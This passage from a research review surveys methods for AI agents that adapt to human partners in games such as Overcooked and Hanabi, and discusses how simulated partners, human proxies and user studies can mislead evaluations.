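Neural networks then learn to predict a cook's next intention, such as picking up an onion from the pile. Each group has its own network, and a general network is trained on all the groups. The general network adjusts its predictions to what the current partner has done so far, and the agent picks the specialist for the group whose network's predictions best match the general network's. The agent has no history to use at the start of a game, so it begins with a random specialist. An earlier agent, PECAN, avoids this random choice by estimating a partner's skill level from previous games with that partner, but this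 doesn't help with a stranger.

Ni and colleagues tested the method with simulated partners in seven kitchens. It matched or beat a single generalist in six kitchens when the agent could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when its view was restricted. Its lead also grew with the size of the training population, because a generalist tends to learn behaviour that works only tolerably with everyone.

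A rival agent that chose its specialist by Bayesian updating was more likely to take the action that the partner's original teammate would have taken, but it scored lower on average. Some actions presumably matter much more than others, so an agent can match the teammate more often and still score lower by missing the important ones.

### What the partner is able to do

A partner who never carries plates may be unable to, or may prefer other jobs. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) estimates a partner's abilities because they also apply to new tasks, while a favourite strategy may not.

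After each task, the agent generates 500 hypothetical partners with different combinations of abilities and plans how it would have done the task with each. It keeps the combinations whose plans resemble what happened. If the partner can chop in 10 of the 40 combinations it keeps, the agent gives her a 25% chance of being able to chop and plans the next task as if she can't.

In a simulated household, the agent's estimate of which of 20 abilities its partner had was almost perfect after five tasks. The simulated partner corrected about 75% of the agent's actions at first, but this fell to under 30% for a capable partner and under 5% for one with few abilities. In Overcooked, the estimates also improved, but the corrections hardly changed for two of three partner types. Two people with the same abilities can divide the cooking in several equally good ways, so an agent can know its partner's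 abilities and still be unable to predict her actions.

The researchers also recorded 225 games by 15 people, who were barred from certain actions. The original method kept very few combinations, because people seldom followed its plan. A second version compares each game with up to 50 varied plans per combination. It cut the share of wrongly judged abilities from 49% to 29%, from 75% to 39% and from 46% to 27% for the three sets of restrictions.

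That is a large improvement over a poor starting point. In two of the three sets, people weren't allowed to use three of the ten abilities, so an agent that assumed they could use all ten would have been wrong about only 30% of them. The analysis also used recorded games, so it doesn't show whether people would work better with an agent that had these estimates.

### Partner models that nobody designed

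An agent may learn to identify partners without being given a list of types. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Overcooked using a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. They rewarded the agents only for the soup. Partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent could order its partner to do either job.

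The researchers then trained simple programs, called probes, to read the partner's two speeds from the agent's memory. The probes did no better than chance at the start of a game but improved as it went on. The agent also tended to give partners, including ones it had never met, the job they were faster at, so it was probably using the information.

When the researchers took away the agent's power to give orders, the probes found much less in its memory. It held less information about its partner's speeds than the memory of an agent trained with only one partner. Knowing that a partner is slow at serving is most useful to an agent that can give her another job.

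In another test, the agent's partner changed halfway through a game, from one who was fast at preparing ingredients to one who was fast at serving. Soup production fell and then recovered in all three kitchens as the agent reassigned the new partner. But these partners obeyed every order. A person might ignore an instruction or resent it, and then the agent could learn little from her speed about how useful the order was.

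### Language models and learning in context

A language model can pick up a partner's habits from a record of the current game, without any further training. Jing, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning* (2026), use one language model to predict the partner's next action and another to predict what happens in the kitchen. For each action it could take, their agent simulates ten possible futures, choosing its own later moves at random. It values the action by the best of the ten:

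Q(a) = max (total reward in future 1, …, total reward in future 10)

The agent then takes the action with the highest value and adds what happened to its record.

The first model predicted 50% to 62% of the partner's actions correctly, compared with 16% to 18% for random guesses. Even at 62% accuracy, errors add up quickly over a long simulation. Choosing the best simulated future can also make the agent overestimate how well its plan will work, because that may be the future in which the partner happened to be most helpful. The agent still generally outscored population-trained agents and other language-model agents when paired with human proxies, and simulating more futures tended to improve its score. It used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so a larger model might predict partners better.

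*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) turns a language model's reasoning into a tree of readable rules, part of which predicts the partner's behaviour. For example, if a soup is ready and the tree predicts that the partner will deliver it, the agent starts on onions for the next one. In a test with real people, the full version had the highest average score in all five kitchens. A version that made predictions but didn't base its actions on them came second, and one without predictions came last. Most of the differences were statistically significant.

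Learning from a record of play doesn't always work. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* tested sequence models, which are built like language models but trained on game records instead of text. It trained them on about 150 million steps of play with 80 simulated partners, then paired them with hand-written partners of a different kind.

In familiar kitchens, two types of sequence model averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points, while an agent that moved at random averaged 7.4. Much of each average came from partners who could do the whole job alone. The models didn't improve over successive games with the same partner. Longer records, larger networks and information about the partner's actions didn't reliably fix this.

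Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents adapted much better, but their problem was easier. The new partners differed from the old ones only in speed, and the agents could tell them what to do, whereas the sequence models had to recognise unfamiliar strategies with a limited view of the kitchen. The two results suggest that memory is enough when new partners differ in ways the agent has practised with, but not when they use a new kind of strategy.

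### Adapting to someone who is adapting to you

An agent can follow every change in its partner without understanding that it caused some of them. Suppose a patient driver has a 5% chance of becoming pushy after a car holds firm, and a 20% chance after it gives way. Fixed share would apply the same α in both cases. The car would recognise pushy drivers and adjust to them, but it would never count making them pushy as a cost of giving way. To do that, its model would need

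P(next type | current type, agent's action)

Most of the methods in this section have no such term.

| Agent | What it infers | Does it expect the partner to adapt to it? | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALENTS | Strategy cluster | No; it allows for changes but not for causing them | 119 recruits |
| Ni and colleagues' specialists | Group of similar partners | No | None |
| Tisnikar and colleagues' agent | Abilities | No | Recorded games by 15 people |
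| Mon-Williams and colleagues' agent | Speed at two jobs | Only that she obeys orders | None |
| Jing and colleagues' agent | Next actions | Only to changes in the kitchen | Human proxies |
| Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot | Willingness to switch | Yes | 69 people |
| Biswas and colleagues' NestRL | A summary of her past play | Yes, through its training partners | 25 people |

The table-carrying robot combines the two ideas, because it identifies how readily a person adapts to it. Li and colleagues leave the question of how to influence partners towards better strategies to future work.

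Such methods are still rare. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, found adaptation of any kind in 27. The AI adapted to the person in 8 of these, the person adapted to the AI in 12, and each adapted to the other in only 7.

Designers could build reactive types from records of how people treat agents. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) estimated which strategies people use against an AI, in an experiment where 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a GPT-5.2 chatbot or another person. A strategy such as "cooperate until the other player defects" specifies how the person will respond to the agent.

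Reactive types are harder to tell apart, though. Someone who always cooperates and someone who cooperates until betrayed look identical to an agent that never defects. The agent could find out which partner it has by defecting once, but the second person would then stop cooperating.

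## Do the usual tests show that an agent works well with people?

An agent that can tell simulated partners apart may still fail with people. Whether its designers discover this depends on the test, which usually pairs the agent with unfamiliar programs, human proxies or people.

Testing an agent with programs costs less than testing it with people. In cross-play, researchers train several agents separately and then have them play together. A low score shows that the agents rely on private codes, like those of the agents that learned together in the salad kitchen. A high score is less informative. Chirra and colleagues call compatibility between separate training runs necessary but not sufficient for working with strangers. They add that a varied set of unfamiliar programs may not resemble the partners an agent will meet. Simmons and colleagues note that researchers rarely check whether cross-play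 ranks agents in the same order as people would, and they plan a study with people to make that comparison.

Human proxies are easy to run once built, and they show whether an agent copes with the kind of play in the recordings they were built from. Only a test with people can show how people will treat a particular agent, and its result may not hold for other people, other tasks or longer periods.

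### Do programs and people use the same signals?

In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured how much Hanabi players rely on unspoken meaning. They calculated how often the played cards should fail, given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints, and subtracted the actual failure rate. If cards should fail 40% of the time but fail only 14% of the time, the gap is 26 percentage points. The players must be getting extra information, for example from their partner's choice of hint.

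The gap was 26.2 points in pairs of people, 16.4 points for people playing with AI partners, and −0.6 points in pairs of AI agents. A test that pairs these agents with each other would miss a skill that people use constantly.

The AI pairs were simple rule-based programs, though, and mostly played cards they knew were safe. Fukushima and colleagues also tested agents trained with Off-Belief Learning. At the first level of this method, an agent interprets earlier moves literally, and at each higher level it infers more from them. The gap rose from 1.6 points at the lowest level to 21.7 at the highest. Programs can evidently use implied meaning, but the meaning they use may differ from what a person intended.

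### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Dizdarević and colleagues built their Hanabi proxies from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games on a website whose players follow a published set of conventions. They began with behaviour cloning. The clones were fragile, and in three-player games with copies of themselves they lost all their lives about 70% of the time. The researchers therefore let them practise with copies of themselves, minimising

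(1 − λ) × (loss from playing badly) + λ × (distance from the clone's choices)

Here λ sets how strongly training holds the proxy to human-like play. Practice cut the share of three-player games scoring zero to about 0.3%.

The researchers checked in three ways that the proxies still played like people:

- The proxies worked well with the original clones.
- They predicted 63% of people's moves in unseen two-player games and about 44% in three-player games, which was 3 to 8 points below the clones.
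- They gave hints about as often as people did, and knew about as much about the cards they played.

These checks are reassuring, but two players can give the same number of hints and mean different things by them. The most direct check would be to have people play with the proxies, which Dizdarević and colleagues leave to future work.

They released 3,079 of the games (1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three) for others to train on. They keep the proxies and the rest of the data private so that nobody can tune an agent to the test. Entrants register in advance and get one run of 1,000 games. An optional second part tests how well an agent predicts people's moves.

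| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to a clone of the released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone of the released games, improved by practice | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
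| Clone of the released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *For comparison:* best response to a clone of all the games | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| *For comparison:* the proxies with each other | 22.76 | 20.86 |

The best two-player agent used no human data, so the other methods gained little from the released games. The language model DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games and is now old. Chirra and colleagues have since reported the highest scores with these proxies. Their agent learns by self-play, but its training favours moves that a program written by a language model would choose.

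### Training and testing on the same people

The two best-response agents in the table learned by the same method, but one trained with a clone of the released games and the other with a clone of the full collection, the same data used to build the proxies. The second agent scored about 3 points higher with two players and 7 points higher with three. Some of this gain would probably carry over to real people, because a clone built from more games is a better model of them. The rest may come from matching peculiarities of the proxies, and a test that uses only the proxies can't show how much of the gain comes from each.

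A test can also repeat a model's mistake. In the yielding example, designers might build a human model from half the recordings and test the agent with a proxy built from the other half, as Carroll and colleagues did for Overcooked. If the recorded drivers had met only cautious cars, the proxy would yield to a bold car about as often as the model predicts, and the test would miss the later drop in yielding. Splitting the data exposes errors caused by a small sample, but not errors common to both halves.

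*Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) uses the same simulated person to generate both the training data and the test. This lets the researchers measure how far their human model is from a perfect one, which they couldn't do with real people. The result applies to real people only as far as the simulated person resembles them.

Hanabi proxies respond to what their partner has done so far in a game but don't learn from one game to the next, so they can't show whether people would come to trust an agent or exploit it.

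### Language models in place of people

Developers often test customer-service agents by having language models play the customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and almost never wrote a short message. The simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and rarely complained.

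More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When told how people behave, one model became more human-like in some ways but less so overall.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated customers made an agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse than it was on hard ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an agent tuned on simulated customers might serve these speakers worse without its developers noticing.

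Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents widely with simulations, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order.

### What people value in a teammate

The 2021 Hanabi study found that people clearly preferred one of two programs with which they scored about equally. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, looked for measurable properties that could predict such preferences. They first had a large set of Hanabi agents play each other, then tested eight with 241 people:

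- three rule-based programs: SmartBot, HolmesBot and one that moved at random
- Other-Play and Any-Play, two learned agents designed to work with unfamiliar partners
- three levels of Off-Belief Learning

Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agent was which, and rated each agent as a teammate. The first game with each agent was practice.

| Property of the agent | Correlation with the rating | With the random program included |
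|---|---|---|
| How strongly one player's move is linked to the next player's | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Variety of its actions | 0.30 | −0.09 |
| Score with separately trained agents of its own type | 0.23 | – |
| Score in the games with people | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| How often it discards a card it knows is playable | −0.20 | −0.45 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Score with unrelated programs | 0.05 | 0.37 |

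People earned an extra dollar for each point in their average score, so they had a reason to care about it. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 between score and ratings means that the score explains only about 4% of the variation in ratings. The property most strongly correlated with ratings explains about 11%. Other-Play and Any-Play did best of the eight when paired with unrelated programs, but people gave them low ratings.

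Obvious blunders seemed to matter to people. They could click a button to mark a move as questionable, and in 43% of the clicks made after the agent played a card, the agent should have known the card would fail. Siu and colleagues estimate that an agent's rating falls by 9 points out of 35 when it discards cards it knows are playable 1 percentage point more often. But apart from the random program, the agents did this in at most 0.5% of their moves, so the estimate extends beyond the data.

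Designers shouldn't turn these correlations directly into rewards. The random program had the most varied actions and the lowest rating, so an agent rewarded only for variety could become useless. With eight agents, there are only eight values of most properties, no matter how many people rate the agents. The agents also differed in many ways at once.

People rated the Off-Belief agents among the highest, so people can like a learned teammate at least as much as a rule-based one. Off-Belief Learning also did far better than Other-Play with the Hanabi proxies. This is one of the few cases where results with proxies and with people can be compared, and they agree.

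### How a good score can hide poor teamwork

In most Overcooked kitchens, one player can do nearly all the work, so a team can score well even if its members ignore each other. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) measure how much partners depend on each other in *Who is Helping Whom?*. They describe every action by the conditions it needs and those it creates. If one player puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the second action depends on the first. The dependence is constructive if the onion ends up in a finished soup and doesn't return to the first player unchanged. The second requirement rules out the pointless passing back and forth that Sheng and Paleja saw.

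The researchers recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot, to play with four kinds of agent. Cooperation was optional in one kitchen, but in the other neither player could finish a soup alone.

| Agent | Optional: score | Constructive dependences | Offers ignored | Required: score | Constructive dependences | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
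| Maximum-entropy population | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| Hidden preferences (Yu and colleagues) | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

An "offer" is an action by the person that the agent could have built on, such as leaving an onion on the counter. Where cooperation was optional, the agents ignored most offers, and the score was only weakly correlated with constructive dependence (r = 0.19). The correlation was strong (r = 0.81) where cooperation was required, partly because players there can't make soup without passing things to each other.

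Low dependence isn't always bad. Two cooks who each make their own soup may be dividing the work sensibly, and someone who puts down an onion may only want a free hand. The measure is most useful alongside the score. When paired with copies of themselves in the optional kitchen, COLE and the hidden-preference agent both scored 120, but COLE had 10.2 constructive dependences and the hidden-preference agent had 1.8. A person who likes to pass ingredients might work much better with COLE.

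Biswas and colleagues also added constructive dependence to the training reward. In simulation, the agents cooperated more and scored about the same, but the researchers didn't test them with people.

A score can also differ from what people think of the outcome. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the automatic scoring marked some conversations as failures, but customers judged 71% of them successful.

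### Short sessions, small kitchens and shared scores

Most studies with people are brief. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, paid online volunteers played one game of 200 steps with each agent, and the typical session took 34 minutes. The games in the TALENTS and NestRL studies were also short. This gives people little time to find an agent's weaknesses, and volunteers paid to finish may not look for them.

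The choice of volunteers can change the result. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), AI agents were better Hanabi partners than human experts overall, but experts were better partners for other experts. Each group played few games, so this is only a trend.

Players in Overcooked share a score, so the game doesn't test whether a person can exploit the agent. An agent could top every Overcooked ranking and still be as easy to exploit on a road as the car that always backed off the one-lane bridge. Tests on small grids also leave out physical danger, bystanders and most of the goals people have on a real street.

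Many studies give people little chance to learn. Berger (2024), in *Projects*, describes a re-analysis of 74 studies of people working with AI, only 10 of which gave people feedback. Studies that let people learn from feedback tended to report greater gains from combining people and AI.

### What longer studies find

In *CooT* (2025), 36 people each played 32 rounds of Overcooked. Many noticed that the agent, which learns from earlier rounds, was getting better at working with them, and half chose it as their favourite partner.

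Opinions can also change between sessions. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) followed teams over three sessions. People at first rated a supposed AI teammate as less helpful than a human in the same role, but the difference had almost disappeared by the third session. A person was secretly controlling the "AI", so the study shows how people's attitudes change but doesn't show how well they adapt to a real agent's behaviour.

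In *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 17 student teams held discussions of about ten minutes with a language-model teammate over several weeks of real coursework. In nine teams the agent challenged quick agreement, and in eight it encouraged quiet members to speak. Students rated the encouraging agent less helpful than the challenging one in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader". But its teams rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at first and higher by the end (p = 0.015), a change that a study of the first session alone would have missed.

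The agent may have helped the students work together, or they may have bonded over putting up with it. Nixon and colleagues found that the teams with the lowest opinion of the agent improved most, which fits the second explanation, but 17 teams are too few to settle the question. The researchers measured students' opinions of their teamwork, not the quality of their work.

### What a test of human adaptation must record

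The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* found almost no studies that measure whether people and an AI that adapt to each other do better over time. A rising score isn't enough, because it can have several causes. Suppose teams average 50 points in their first session and 80 in their tenth. Two comparison groups would help to explain the increase:

| Partner | Score in session 10 | What could explain the rise from 50 |
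|---|---|---|
| A different agent each session | 60 | Practice at the game |
| The same agent, with its learning switched off | 72 | Practice, and getting used to the agent |
| The same agent, with its learning on | 80 | Both of these, and the agent's learning |

If the effects simply add up, practice is worth 10 points, getting used to the agent 12, and the agent's learning 8.

Researchers also need to record each action, the situation and what the agent did in earlier encounters. In the yielding example, they would compare the share of drivers who yield at their first, tenth and hundredth meeting with the bold car to the share among drivers who keep meeting a cautious one. When the person and the agent have different goals, researchers have to record each one's result separately, because a driver who learns to push in may gain exactly what the car loses. Asking people periodically what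 they want and what they expect the agent to do would help researchers tell whether people have a new goal or a better way of pursuing an old one.

Researchers should record which version of the agent each person met. Nixon and colleagues changed their agent after the first session, and companies update their cars much more often. Researchers could also change the agent's rule on purpose late in the study. If drivers who had learned to push in start yielding again once the car stops giving way, they were responding to the car and hadn't just become worse drivers.
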